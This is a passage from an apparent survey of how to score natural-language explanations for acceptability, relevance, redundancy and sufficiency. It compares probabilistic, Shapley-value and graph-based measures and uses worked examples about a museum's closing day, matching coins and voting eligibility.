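The difference arises because an explanation of a wrong answer must have a false premise or a gap in its reasoning. If its premises were true and fully sufficient for the claim, the claim would be true. Annotators who don't rate factuality can catch only the gap. For example, suppose the claim "The Eiffel Tower is taller than the Empire State Building" is supported by "The Eiffel Tower is 500 metres tall" and "The Empire State Building is 443 metres tall". Both premises are relevant, neither is redundant, and the claim follows from them. The only fault is that the first premise is false, since the Eiffel Tower is about 330 metres tall.

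The clean result for science is partly due to the instructions, which cap an explanation's sufficiency score at 3 if any premise scores 2 or less for factuality. It shows that the annotators noticed the errors, not that explanations of science are better. False premises were common there too, and 28 percent of the science decompositions had at least one. The two sets also have different questions, so this was not a controlled test of leaving factuality out, although that is logically the most likely cause of the difference.

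Omitting the rating was reasonable for a tree-building program, because the program should reject the false height later, when it looks for a source. But if someone used the same sufficiency score on a finished explanation and did no search afterwards, they would have no way to catch a false premise in a well-reasoned explanation.

### Premises with no agreed truth value

Some premises don't suit a factuality rating, such as those that come from the question itself. If a science question gives "two sticks are rubbed together" as an example of a force producing heat, no particular sticks make that statement true. Weir and colleagues' instructions allow full marks for such premises because the question supplies the situation. They also allow full marks for generalizations whose only exceptions are extreme cases irrelevant to the question.

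Value judgements are harder to assess. For example, someone might explain why a city should close a street to cars by writing, "Children's safety matters more than drivers' convenience, and closing the street would prevent accidents." The second premise is a prediction that evidence can support, but the first is a value judgement. Johnson and Blair used premises of this kind to argue against requiring truth, because ethical statements may be neither true nor false. Allen replied in 1997 that one could require truth wherever it applies and use another standard elsewhere. He also noted that textbooks usually define a premise as a statement that is true or false, so anyone who makes this objection needs a different definition.

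Freeman thinks that value judgements can be justified, and therefore acceptable, in much the same way as other beliefs. Suppose someone knows that an action would keep a promise, knows of nothing else morally relevant about it, and has no reason to look further. She is then justified in believing that she ought to do it. An evaluator can therefore check whether the explanation overlooks a competing consideration, such as access for ambulances when the street is closed.

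A probability can be assigned here too if it measures commitment, as Godden and Zenker propose. Almost nothing might make a parent retract the premise about safety, while a delivery driver might give it up after one awkward example. The score then describes a person's attitude, so an evaluator has to specify whose attitude it should reflect. No transcript or encyclopedia will bring the surprisal to zero for everyone.

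*A Critical-Rationalist Approach To Premise Acceptability* (2010) starts from the audience because we typically argue with people who are reluctant to accept a claim, and we persuade them by showing that it follows from premises they do accept. An automatic score based on audience acceptance may reward telling people what they already think. Govier insists that acceptability differs from acceptance, since an audience can accept a premise without good reason. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) compares arguments using separate criteria for whether the premises are rationally worthy of belief and whether the target audience would accept the arguments and the way they are stated.

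An explanation can also make explicit that it depends on a value. Govier allows a reader to accept a premise provisionally, for the sake of argument, and the claim is then only provisionally acceptable. "If you put children's safety first, the city should close the street" is easier to assess than the original, because a reader can judge the reasoning without sharing the value.

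## Relevance: does each premise make a difference?

"Steel mills employ thousands of people" is an acceptable premise, but it doesn't support the claim that steel conducts electricity. Govier defines a statement as positively relevant to a claim if its truth counts in favor of the claim's truth, and Godden and Zenker adopt this definition. The automatic metrics differ on whether a premise has to support the claim by itself or add support beyond what the other premises provide.

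An older definition, which the philosopher George Bowles traces to Keynes and criticizes, says that p is relevant to q, on background evidence h, if adding p to h changes the probability of q. This definition can test whether a premise makes a difference by itself, if h contains only what the reader knew beforehand, or whether it adds something to the other premises, if h also contains them.

### Two definitions

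Godden and Zenker compare the claim's probability given the reason with its starting probability:

- R is positively relevant to C if P(C | R) > P(C), so that i > 1.
- R is irrelevant to C if P(C | R) = P(C), so that i = 1.
- R is negatively relevant to C if P(C | R) < P(C), so that i < 1.

Here i is the impact factor, and its logarithm is the information gain. Godden and Zenker usually let R stand for all the premises joined. They suggest, though, that a sentence that doesn't raise the claim's probability by itself might count as a separate premise but not a separate reason.

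Sanders and colleagues test each premise with the other already in place. For a claim h with premises h₁ and h₂, both of these must hold:

I(h | h₁, h₂) < I(h | h₂)

I(h | h₁, h₂) < I(h | h₁)

Since I is surprisal, the first line requires h₁ to provide some conditional information gain given h₂, and the second requires the same of h₂ given h₁. With three or more premises, the natural extension is to leave out one at a time and check whether the surprisal rises.

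Weir and colleagues use both tests. They call a premise irrelevant if it fails Godden and Zenker's test, meaning that the premise alone doesn't change how well the claim is supported. They call it redundant if it fails Sanders and colleagues' test, meaning that removing it while keeping the other premises doesn't change that support.

### Repeating a premise

Suppose the traveler gets an explanation with three premises: today is Monday, the museum closes on Mondays, and Monday is the museum's closing day. By itself, the third premise raises the probability that the museum is closed from 0.125 to 0.16, as the second does, so it is relevant on Godden and Zenker's definition. Given the first two premises, the third leaves the probability at 0.96. Its conditional gain is zero, so it is not relevant on the other definition.

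But the second premise fails too, because the third makes it unnecessary. A program that deleted every premise with no conditional gain would delete both and leave the traveler with even odds. It has to delete one, recalculate, and then test the rest. Dividing royalties this way raises the same problem. *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) considers two copyright owners with nearly identical data. Removing either owner's data barely changes the model, so both get a score near zero, and possibly no royalties, even if the data were crucial.

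The instructions for raters treat copies differently. Weir and colleagues give the lowest redundancy score only to the second of two paraphrases, which keeps one copy but makes the score depend on sentence order. Sanders and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4 rate their trees, and they instructed it to give both copies a 0.

It is less clear how to score premises that partly overlap. Sanders and colleagues told their human annotators that "Turtles are animals" and "Turtles are reptiles" contain different information. Under the GPT-4 prompt, a premise gets 0 if the other premise entails it. Every reptile is an animal, so "Turtles are animals" should get 0. The human and GPT-4 distinctness scores therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

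### Premises that only work together

The claim that two flipped fair coins match has probability 1/2. Learning only that the first coin is heads leaves it at 1/2, and so does learning only that the second is heads. Learning both makes the claim certain.

Under Godden and Zenker's definition, each premise is irrelevant on its own, with an impact factor of exactly 1. Under Sanders and colleagues' definition, each is relevant, because adding it to the other lowers the claim's surprisal from 1 bit to 0. The second result is clearly better, because the two premises together prove the claim and both are needed.

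The coin example also contradicts a remark in Weir and colleagues' paper that an irrelevant premise is "by definition also redundant". "The first coin is heads" is irrelevant by their definition because it changes nothing on its own, but it isn't redundant, because removing it from the full argument lowers the probability from 1 to 1/2. The remark does hold for a premise like the one about steel mills, which adds nothing to any combination of premises.

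This matters because one scoring rule gives a premise that makes no difference in isolation 2 out of 5 for relevance, and another caps sufficiency at 3 if any premise scores 2 or less for relevance. An annotator who followed both literally would have to fail the coin argument, although it is deductively valid. The annotator would get the coins right by using a different question from the same instructions, which is whether the premise would be necessary in some decomposition, even an over-pedantic one.

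Philosophers call arguments of this kind linked. *Hybrid Arguments* (Vorobej, 1995) distinguishes linked arguments, in which no premise is relevant by itself, from convergent arguments, in which every premise is. In a hybrid argument, a premise that is irrelevant by itself supplements a relevant one, and together they provide a further reason that the relevant premise alone does not. Freeman (2024), replying to critics of his account of linked arguments, also discusses premises that are irrelevant individually but combine into one relevant reason.

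A medical test gives an example of a hybrid argument. Suppose a patient has a 10 percent chance of having a disease, and a positive result raises it to 50 percent. The premise "This laboratory never makes mistakes" is not about her health, so by itself it leaves the chance at 10 percent. Added to the positive result, it raises the chance from 50 to 100 percent. A program that discarded premises with no effect of their own would discard this one, even though it makes the diagnosis certain when combined with the test result.

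### Two reasons that each suffice

Dana lives in the United States, and an explanation gives two reasons why she can't vote in the presidential election: she is fifteen, and she is not a citizen. Suppose one resident in ten is too young to vote, one in ten is not a citizen, the two are independent, and nothing else prevents anyone from voting. The claim that she can't vote then has a probability of 0.19 before either reason is given, and either reason alone raises it to 1.

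Each reason has an information gain of 2.40 bits by itself and none once the other is given. Therefore, although each is complete and correct, both fail Sanders and colleagues' definition and get at most 2 out of 5 for redundancy under Weir and colleagues' rules.

The result also depends on tiny differences in probability. If each reason had raised the probability to only 0.98, and both together to 0.999, each would have added 0.03 bits to the other and passed, giving a slightly worse argument a perfect relevance score.

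Measures of how premises interact don't separate Dana's reasons from repetition either. In *Dependent and Independent Reasons* (1991), Robert Yanal proposed that premises depend on one another when they jointly offer more than the ordinary sum of what they offer separately. A similar comparison works in bits. The museum premises jointly provide 0.58 bits more than the sum of their separate gains, and the coin premises 1 bit more. "Today is Monday", stated twice, provides 2 bits less than the sum, and Dana's reasons 2.40 bits less. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) averages such a quantity over many queries to compare programs that fetch documents for language models. It counts a shortfall as redundancy, so by its standard Dana's two reasons are as redundant as two copies of one sentence.

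The difference appears when a premise might be false. If "today is Monday" is wrong, repeating it doesn't help. But if Dana turns out to be eighteen, she still can't vote, because she isn't a citizen. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure of each reason. With the first reason alone, the reader's probability for the claim is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91, and with both it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. The second reason removes most of the reader's remaining doubt. The conditional gain misses this because it treats every premise as certain.

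Whether the second reason is a fault depends on who uses the explanation. A tree-building program needs only one proof, so once it has confirmed Dana's age, it wastes time by checking her citizenship. A reader who can't check either fact is better off with both. Sanders and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4 suits that reader better than their formula does, because it has GPT-4 check whether one premise entails the other. Being fifteen doesn't entail being a foreigner, so both reasons get full marks for distinctness.

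Another solution is to treat Dana's reasons as two separate arguments and test the premises within each, but that requires knowing which premises belong together. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) argues that there may be no fact of the matter about whether a given argument is linked or convergent, and the museum example shows why. "Today is Monday" is a fair reason by itself, but it is also part of a much stronger reason when combined with the museum's rule.

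### Dividing the credit

Each premise's share of the gain depends on the order, so the two definitions give different scores. Godden and Zenker's definition scores every premise as if it came first, and Sanders and colleagues' as if it came last. In the museum example, the two premises' scores add up to about 2.4 bits under the first definition and about 3.5 under the second, although their actual total is 2.94.

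The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players, avoids choosing an order. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) describes it as the average contribution over all possible orders. It is the only method that satisfies four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Interchangeable premises get equal shares.
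- A premise that never adds anything gets zero.
- If the score is the sum of two other scores, each share is the sum of the shares under those two.

For two premises, it is simply the average of the gain when the premise comes first and the gain when it comes last.

| Premise | Gain if first | Gain if last | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Today is Monday" (with the museum's rule) | 2.00 | 2.58 | 2.29 |
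| "The museum closes on Mondays" (with the day) | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| Each coin premise | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Each copy of "today is Monday", stated twice | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Each reason why Dana can't vote | 2.40 | 0 | 1.20 |

This helps with dividing credit. The coin premises each get half a bit, and neither Dana's reasons nor the two copies fall to zero. But the Shapley value is poor at finding faults because it hides redundancy. *MinShap* (2026), a paper on choosing variables for a statistical model, shows that a variable can have a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once all the others are known, because it contributes in the orders where it comes early. In the table, each copy of "today is Monday" gets a full bit even though either copy could be removed.

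The average also doesn't distinguish overlap from cooperation. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) shows that, with two contributors, each one's Shapley value is its unique contribution plus half of what they share and half of what they produce only together. If a premise that provides 1 bit is stated twice, each copy therefore gets a value of 0.5 bits, the same as each coin premise, even though deleting a copy does no harm and deleting a coin premise ruins the argument.

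Repetition can even shift credit to a different premise. When the traveler hears the museum's rule twice in different words, the two versions get about 0.28 bits each. Their total is 0.55 bits, down from 0.65 when the rule is stated once. The share of "today is Monday" rises from 2.29 to 2.39 bits, although that premise has not changed.

For the two or three premises of a decomposition, reporting the first and last gains separately is more informative. A high first gain with no last gain indicates repetition or a spare reason, while no first gain with a high last gain indicates premises that depend on each other. This requires four probabilities for two premises and eight for three.

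Order matters more in the long reasoning that some language models write before they answer. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) interrupts a model partway through its reasoning and forces it to answer. If the model can already give the right answer, the remaining steps count as redundant. This measure therefore counts a pointless step as redundant if it comes at the end but as needed if it comes near the beginning.

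*Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) instead considers what a step adds when all the other steps, earlier and later, are known. It proves that the average information a step adds about the answer can't exceed the uncertainty about that step given the earlier ones. A step that an ideal reasoner could predict from the earlier steps therefore adds nothing. This includes every intermediate conclusion in a strict proof, even though people need those conclusions to follow the proof. Entailment trees largely avoid this problem because raters score one decomposition at a time, so they don't weigh an intermediate conclusion against the statements that support it.

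### Degrees and direction

Relevance comes in degrees. Weir and colleagues note that "the earth has oxygen" is technically relevant to "birds can fly", since birds breathe oxygen, but less relevant than "birds have wings".

Information gain explains the ranking. If the claim can't be true without the premise, then P(R | C) is 1 and the impact factor is 1/P(R), so the gain equals the premise's surprisal. Suppose someone wonders whether an unfamiliar animal can fly, which requires both wings and oxygen. If she thought it had a one-in-four chance of having wings, learning that it has them gives her 2 bits. If she was already 98 percent sure that there is oxygen where it lives, confirming it gives her only 0.03 bits.

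The problem of old evidence affects the original claim about birds. If the reader is already certain of both premises, wings and oxygen score as equally irrelevant, so neither ranks above the other.

Both definitions also set the threshold at exactly zero, so the oxygen premise passes if it raises the probability at all. Estimated probabilities are almost never exactly equal, so a program needs a minimum gain below which it treats a premise as irrelevant. Similarly, an on-topic premise scores 3 on Weir and colleagues' scale if removing it alone would make only a minimal difference.

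A premise can also count against the claim. Suppose the traveler knows that it is Monday and that the museum closes on Mondays, then reads that the museum is opening today for a festival. Her probability that it is closed might fall from 0.96 to 0.30, a gain of −1.68 bits. Whether a premise supports the claim or counts against it can depend on the other premises. "The first coin is heads" proves that the coins match if the second is heads, and that they don't if the second is tails.

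The measures treat such premises in opposite ways. Sanders and colleagues' formula rejects any premise that raises the claim's surprisal. Weir and colleagues tell annotators to give full relevance marks to a premise that bears on the claim but contradicts it, and to penalize the contradiction under sufficiency instead, so a high relevance score on their scale doesn't mean that the premise supports the claim. Their approach better suits explanations that mention opposing evidence. "Some museums open on holiday Mondays" may lower the probability of the claim, but an honest explanation could well include it, and a score that required every premise to help would favor explanations that leave it out.

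### Shared words and links

In practice, raters often check whether the premise and the claim share a topic. Sanders and colleagues prompt GPT-4 to give a premise full marks for relevance if it mentions any entity or idea in the claim. "Steel mills employ thousands of people" passes because it mentions steel. The health minister's reply about the milk people have with their corn flakes also passes. This test is easy to pass, and GPT-4's average relevance score for the trees was 99.6 out of 100.

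A topic test can also reject good premises. Weir and colleagues give the lowest relevance score to a premise that contains none of the claim's nouns or entities. "All the guards are on strike" shares no noun with "the museum is closed today", but it is a strong reason to believe that claim.

Kotonya and Toni (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, propose measures that use links between statements instead of probabilities. They represent an explanation of a fact-checking verdict as a graph, in which an arrow from one statement to another can mean that the first supports the second, or only that they have something in common. For an explanation with N statements, they define three scores:

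- **Weak relevance:** the number of statements with some path of arrows to the verdict, divided by N.
- **Strong relevance:** the number of statements with an arrow directly to the verdict, divided by N.
- **Redundancy:** 1 minus the fraction of statements that both come from the input and belong to one connected graph. The best score is 0.

One of Kotonya and Toni's examples is the claim that a daffodil plant can live for more than two years. The first statement is that daffodils belong to the genus *Narcissus*, whose plants are perennial, and the second is that perennials live for at least two years. An arrow runs from the first statement to the second, and another from the second to the claim. If we leave the claim out of the count, weak relevance is 1 and strong relevance is 1/2. Strong relevance is low because of the chain's length, not because of a fault in the reasoning. If we count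 the claim, as the definitions literally require, strong relevance can reach 1 only if the claim has an arrow to itself, which they rule out elsewhere as circular.

The redundancy score has a more serious problem, because it doesn't match its definition. An explanation is defined as non-redundant if removing any statement would stop it from explaining the verdict, but calculating the score doesn't involve removing statements. If the input states the fact about *Narcissus* twice in different words, and both versions have an arrow to the statement about perennials, redundancy is still 0. But an essential piece of background knowledge counts as redundant if it isn't in the input.

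The definition is too strict as they apply it. When they remove a statement, they still count what remains as an explanation if it contains the verdict and something from the input. If both daffodil statements come from the input, removing either one leaves an "explanation", so both count as redundant, although the argument needs both.

Graph scores avoid the problem with the coins, since a person can draw an arrow from each premise to the claim without calculating the effect of either premise alone. But the person or program that draws the arrows has already decided which premises are relevant. If an arrow means only that two statements have something in common, the statement about the steel mills gets one too. Kotonya and Toni propose the scores but report no experimental results.

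## Sufficiency: are the premises together enough?

Premises can be acceptable and relevant and still leave too much doubt about the claim. "Today is Monday" is a good reason to think the museum is closed, but a traveler who knows nothing else has only even odds of being right. The sufficiency criterion limits how much doubt may remain. Sanders and colleagues allow none, Godden and Zenker allow doubt up to a chosen threshold, and Blair says the standard depends on the situation.

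### How much doubt may remain?

For a claim h₀ with premises h₁ and h₂, Sanders and colleagues require that

I(h₀ | h₁, h₂) = 0

The premises must therefore make the claim certain. Godden and Zenker instead require that

P(C | R) ≥ t > P(C)

Here t is a threshold between 0 and 1, and R stands for all the premises together, so no single premise has to be enough by itself. The premises must make the claim probable enough to accept, and it must not have been probable enough already. Dividing by P(C) turns this into a condition on the impact factor:

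i ≥ t / P(C) > 1

Sufficient premises are therefore always relevant, and a claim that starts out less probable needs premises with more impact.

With both premises, the traveler gives "the museum is closed today" a probability of 0.96, which leaves 0.06 bits of surprisal. Her premises fail the zero-surprisal standard because the museum might have a special opening. Their impact is 7.68, so they pass a threshold of 0.9, which requires an impact of 0.9 ÷ 0.125 = 7.2, but fail a threshold of 0.99, which requires 7.92. "Today is Monday" alone does not quite make the conclusion more likely than not.

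In practice, Sanders and colleagues are less strict than their formula. They asked annotators whether the claim introduces information that the two premises don't provide, and most people would say the museum claim doesn't. The annotators' average sufficiency score for finished trees was 93.2 out of 100.

The two formulas give opposite results for a claim that is already certain. Suppose a reader is certain that 7 is a prime number, and the explanation is "Steel mills employ thousands of people." The claim has zero surprisal both before and after she reads this, so the explanation is sufficient under the zero-surprisal standard. It would fail Sanders and colleagues' relevance test, but so would a correct proof, since nothing can lower a surprisal of zero. Under Godden and Zenker's definition, no explanation is sufficient for this claim, because its probability starts at 1, already above any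 threshold below 1.

Godden and Zenker added that condition deliberately, so that premises get no credit for a claim that was acceptable without them. But it also affects familiar claims. With a threshold of 0.95, an electrician who is already 99 percent sure that steel conducts electricity can never receive a sufficient explanation of it. And if a claim starts at 0.89 and the threshold is 0.9, a reason that adds one percentage point is sufficient, even though it gains only 0.016 bits. A scorer can avoid both results by starting from a reader who does not yet believe the claim, but that brings back the problem of deciding what the reader knows.

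Neither formula determines what the threshold should be. Godden and Zenker expect it to be above one half in most cases, higher where the standard is "beyond reasonable doubt", and lower where a precaution is worth taking against an unlikely disaster. In *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today*, Blair calls sufficiency a "placeholder" for whatever standard suits the situation. Hitchcock illustrates this with the courts, which demand more proof for a criminal conviction than for a civil judgment because the consequences are more severe. The traveler's threshold also depends on consequences. If wrongly believing that the museum is closed would be nine times as bad for her as wrongly believing that it is open, she should require a probability of at least 0.9.

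For arguments meant to justify a claim, Blair proposed judging sufficiency by the standards of the relevant intellectual community, which change over time. For example, researchers now have stricter rules for designing questionnaires than they did decades ago. Hitchcock thinks Blair can answer the objection that astrologers also form a community with standards, because Blair requires each community to defend its standards by argument, and the tests for those arguments need not belong to that community alone. For automatic scoring, Blair's view implies that a threshold chosen for school science may be wrong for law or medicine.

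### An insufficient reason still counts

It is reasonable not to accept a claim until it reaches the threshold. But Godden and Zenker object to a stronger rule that forbids drawing any inference from an insufficient reason, just as they object to ignoring doubtful premises.

They apply this rule to their example of four equally good reasons, with a threshold just above one half.

| Reason | Probability afterwards | Impact of the reason | Impact required |
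|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 1.50 | 2.94 |
| Second | 0.36 | 1.42 | 1.97 |
| Third | 0.48 | 1.33 | 1.38 |
| Fourth | 0.61 | 1.26 | 1.03 |

The fourth reason has the least impact, but it is the only sufficient one, and only because the other three have already raised the probability. If she had ignored each insufficient reason, she would have stayed at 0.17, despite hearing enough evidence to reach 0.61.

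An informal logician could reply that she should treat the four reasons as a single argument. Godden and Zenker answer that she would then have to store up weak reasons until she had enough. Until then, she would not adjust any other belief that depended on the claim, even if a small change in the claim's probability would have made that belief acceptable.

A tree-building program applies the stronger rule when it discards every decomposition that fails its sufficiency test. This makes sense if the program needs one complete proof, but less sense if no answer has one and the program has to pick the most probable answer. An answer with four weak arguments for it may then be better than an answer with none.

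### A score built from conditions

For Weir and colleagues' human ratings, annotators choose the sufficiency score using a list of more than 30 conditions rather than probabilities. They developed the list by working through examples together.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5 | Complete and sound, with nothing redundant or left implicit |
| 4 | A slight redundancy or gap that would not trouble a human reader |
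| 3 | Coherent, but with one significant flaw, such as a false premise |
| 2 | Two flaws, such as an irrelevant premise and a large gap |
| 1 | Nonsensical, malformed, or contrary to the claim |

Most of the conditions cap the score. Any logical error, however small, or a premise that merely restates the claim caps it at 2. A premise rated 2 or less for factuality or relevance caps it at 3, and a premise rated 3 for factuality, relevance or redundancy caps it at 4. The annotator in effect starts at 5 and applies the lowest cap. Only 27 percent of the decompositions, all written by ChatGPT or GPT-4, received a passing score of 4 or 5. Annotators agreed on these scores more than earlier annotators had on a single yes-or-no question, but their agreement was still far from perfect.

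Because of the caps, the score measures the overall quality of the argument as well as the strength of its support. If the traveler's explanation repeats the museum's rule in different words, the claim's probability stays at 0.96, but the sufficiency score can be at most 4. Averaging the sufficiency score with the separate ratings for factuality, relevance and redundancy therefore counts the same fault twice.

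One decomposition is meant to support the claim that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that widening is a change in the canyon's landscape, that erosion is one process that can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. All three are true, but the decomposition scores 2 because none of them links erosion to the canyon's widening. Deposition, one of the wrong answers, can also change a landscape, so the same argument would support it equally well.

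Weir and colleagues' stated reason for this score doesn't quite follow their own rules. They count two flaws, a gap and a redundant premise, but they gave every premise 5 out of 5 for redundancy. The premise they criticize, that the canyon is a landscape, lost points only for relevance, where it scored 3. The definition of a 2 counts a premise as irrelevant only if it scores 2 or less. The final score is still right, because another condition gives at most 2 to an argument that assumes an effect without linking it directly to its cause.

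The scale is also stricter than it looks about arguments that make a claim only probable. Another decomposition argues that Ordos City is in western China because it is predominantly rural and such areas are often in the west. It scores 2 for fallacious reasoning. Yet if 70 percent of China's predominantly rural areas were in the west and the reader knew nothing else about Ordos, the claim would have a probability of 0.7, and the premises could pass Godden and Zenker's test with a threshold of one half. The instructions for GPT-4 explicitly ask for "strict entailment". This standard suits long trees, where small doubts accumulate, but it brings back some of the deductivism that informal logicians had rejected. A good medical diagnosis could fail it because the evidence makes the diagnosis only probable.

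### When may a scorer fill a gap?

Nearly every explanation leaves a premise unstated, and philosophers call such an argument an enthymeme. A scorer who never supplied the missing premise would fail most ordinary explanations. But always supplying one would let every explanation pass, because any argument becomes valid with the extra premise "if these premises are true, so is the claim".

In *An Axiomatic Study of a Modular Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding*, Ben-Naim, David and Hunter (2025) describe someone who concludes that she should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. Adding "if the report predicts rain, take an umbrella" completes the argument. But adding "if steel mills employ thousands of people, steel conducts electricity" completes the argument about the steel mills in the same way.

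Ben-Naim and colleagues compare possible reconstructions of an argument, which may remove premises as well as add them. Each reconstruction gets a score from 0 to 1 on six criteria:

- **Inference:** the claim follows from the premises.
- **Weighting:** confidence in the premises matches confidence in the claim.
- **Minimality:** no premise is unnecessary.
- **Coherence:** the premises don't contradict each other or, in a stricter version, the original argument.
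- **Similarity:** the reconstruction keeps much of the original and adds little.
- **Granularity:** the reconstruction is as concise or as detailed as the user wants.

These criteria alone don't separate the umbrella reconstruction from the steel mills one. If every statement has the same confidence weight, both reconstructions score 1 for inference, weighting, minimality and coherence, 1/2 on a common measure of similarity, and 1/3 for conciseness. The scores differ only if someone gives the premise about steel mills a low weight. With a weight of 0.1 for that premise and 0.9 for the claim, the weighting score falls from 1 to 0.2. In their examples, Ben-Naim and colleagues assign the weights by hand. Their method can therefore compare reconstructions, but it doesn't determine whether an added premise deserves belief, which is a question of acceptability.

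They also let the mandatory criteria vary with the purpose. Someone reconstructing a scientific argument might reject any version that contradicts the original, while someone reconstructing a political argument, where fallacies are more common, might allow a contradiction.

Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021), in *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, measured how much explanations depend on unstated premises. They used three collections that researchers treat as models of good explanation. WorldTree and QASC explain answers to multiple-choice questions, mostly about science, and e-SNLI explains why one sentence follows from another. Researchers translated each explanation into formal logic and checked whether the answer followed. If it did not, they considered whether adding a reasonable premise would make it follow.

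| Result (percent) | WorldTree | QASC | e-SNLI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 12 | 18 | 31 | 20 |
| Valid, with redundant premises | 27 | 8 | 31 | 22 |
| Missing a plausible premise | 39 | 22 | 18 | 26 |
| Logical error | 6 | 18 | 10 | 11 |
| No discernible argument | 16 | 35 | 10 | 20 |

On average, only 42 percent of the explanations were valid as written. Counting those that lacked only a plausible premise raises the average to 68 percent, and the WorldTree figure from 39 to 78 percent. The exact figures are uncertain because two annotators chose the same category for only 72 percent of the examples they both judged, and because the percentages for each collection match counts out of about 50, although the paper describes samples of 100.

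One WorldTree question asks which trait of bean plants is not affected by changes in the environment. The answer is seed type, and the explanation is that seed type is inherited, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that an organism's environment affects its acquired characteristics. This leaves two gaps. The last premise has to mean that the environment affects *only* acquired characteristics, which Valentino and colleagues accept as a charitable reading. The argument also needs the premise that anything affected by a change in the environment is also affected by the environment. They consider this a plausible principle that the writer forgot, so they classify the argument as invalid but repairable.

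Weir and colleagues would probably be more lenient about the missing principle. Their instructions allow a score of 4 if a ten-year-old would fill in the missing information in the context of the question, and at most 3 otherwise. By this test, the bean explanation could count as sufficient even though it is formally invalid.

Some gaps cannot be filled this way. One QASC explanation supports the answer that chordates belong to the vertebrates by stating that both have a closed circulatory system. The obvious missing premise, that every animal with such a system is a vertebrate, is false because earthworms have one too. Writing out the missing premise is useful because a reader can then judge whether it is acceptable.

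An explanation may also fail to rule out the other answers, as the Grand Canyon explanation does. Valentino and colleagues found that in 27 percent of WorldTree explanations and 49 percent of QASC explanations, more than one answer was plausible and nothing in the explanation favored the correct one. Informal logicians distinguish between local sufficiency, which concerns the step from premises to claim, and global sufficiency, which also requires answering objections and considering alternatives. Weir and colleagues' score mostly measures local sufficiency. If a question asks for the best answer and the explanation doesn't mention the other options, their instructions are to ignore the word "best".

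Scores based on probability do not detect a missing premise if the reader already knows it. For a resident who knows the museum's rule, "today is Monday" is a complete explanation. If the score uses the resident's probabilities, it cannot distinguish an explanation that includes the rule from one that omits it.

### Combining the steps of a chain

A metric that scores an explanation with several steps must combine the steps' scores. Suppose each score is the probability that the step is sound. If ten steps each score 0.95, the mean and the minimum are both 0.95. But if errors are independent, the probability that all ten steps are sound is the product of the scores, 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

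| Chain | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Nine steps of 1 and one of 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two steps of 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The mean doesn't distinguish the chain with one very doubtful step from the chain of ten fairly safe ones. The minimum does, but it doesn't reflect how many steps could go wrong. The product reflects both and ranks the short chain highest.

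When every step is necessary and errors are independent, the product of the steps' probabilities is the probability that all of them are sound. Suppose each of ten steps has a 0.95 probability of being sound. If all the errors came from a single misunderstanding, the probability that all ten were sound would be 0.95, but if no two steps ever failed in the same case, it would be only 0.50. The minimum is therefore the highest this probability can be, and the mean can be higher still. The product is also not the probability that the claim is true, since a claim may be true even if the argument for it fails.

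Sanders and colleagues average the scores of a tree's steps, while Weir and colleagues take the minimum, reasoning that an argument is only as strong as its weakest step. The minimum suits their 1-to-5 scale because it depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying the scores would have no clear meaning, since a 4 is not a probability of 0.8, and averaging them would assume that the difference between 1 and 2 matters as much as that between 4 and 5.

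The same choice arises in programs that generate several solutions to a problem and select one by scoring the steps. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the mean. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compares the product, minimum, maximum and mean on mathematics problems. The maximum did poorly, since one excellent step cannot make up for an error elsewhere. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, but the researchers adopted the minimum because a single error invalidates a proof. The mean may have done better because step scores are unreliable, and one mistakenly low score can sharply lower a good solution's minimum. The test measured only how well each method selected solutions, not how well it identified flawed steps.

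The weakest-link principle applies only to steps that depend on each other. Godden and Zenker point out that their four weak reasons contradict it, because together they support the claim better than any one does. A reader who is 90 percent sure of each of Dana's two reasons for not being able to vote should be 99 percent sure of the claim. Taking the minimum would give 90 percent, and multiplying would give 81 percent, as if both reasons had to be true. A scorer therefore has to distinguish branches of an explanation that are both necessary from branches that are alternatives.

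Means and products can also rank arguments differently when a scorer combines different criteria. Ben-Naim and colleagues reconstruct an argument that Bob is often happy. The original mentions his wealth, his work as a researcher, and the love he gives and receives. One version keeps only his work and adds that researchers are often happy. Another keeps only the love and adds that giving and receiving love usually makes people happy. The work version has the higher average over the six criteria, 0.756 against 0.733, but the love version has the higher product, 0.075 against 0.067. The love version keeps more of the original, so it scores 2/5 for similarity instead of 1/5. This doubles one factor in the product but adds little to the average.

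The product also favors explanations that skip steps. Ten careful steps rated 0.98 each have a product of about 0.82, while a single leap rated 0.9 scores 0.9. A language model trained to maximize the product could therefore learn to write fewer, larger steps, which are harder for a reader to check.

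## Estimating the scores with language models, and the problem of circular explanations

In the museum example, we assumed the traveler's probabilities. A scoring program has to get them from a language model, and the methods for doing this measure different things. Even with good probabilities, an explanation that only restates the answer can score higher than one that gives real reasons.

### The probability of a wording

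A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a sentence's tokens gives the probability of that exact wording, not the probability that the sentence is true. "The museum is closed today" and "The museum is shut today" are true on the same days, but a model may give the first a much higher probability because "closed" is the more usual word. "The museum is, as it happens, closed today" gets an even lower probability.

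Information gain compares the same claim with and without a premise, so the effect of unusual wording partly cancels. It doesn't cancel completely, because a premise also changes which words are likely to come next. A premise about a shut café makes the word "shut" more likely, so it can raise the probability of "The museum is shut today" even if the café has nothing to do with the museum.

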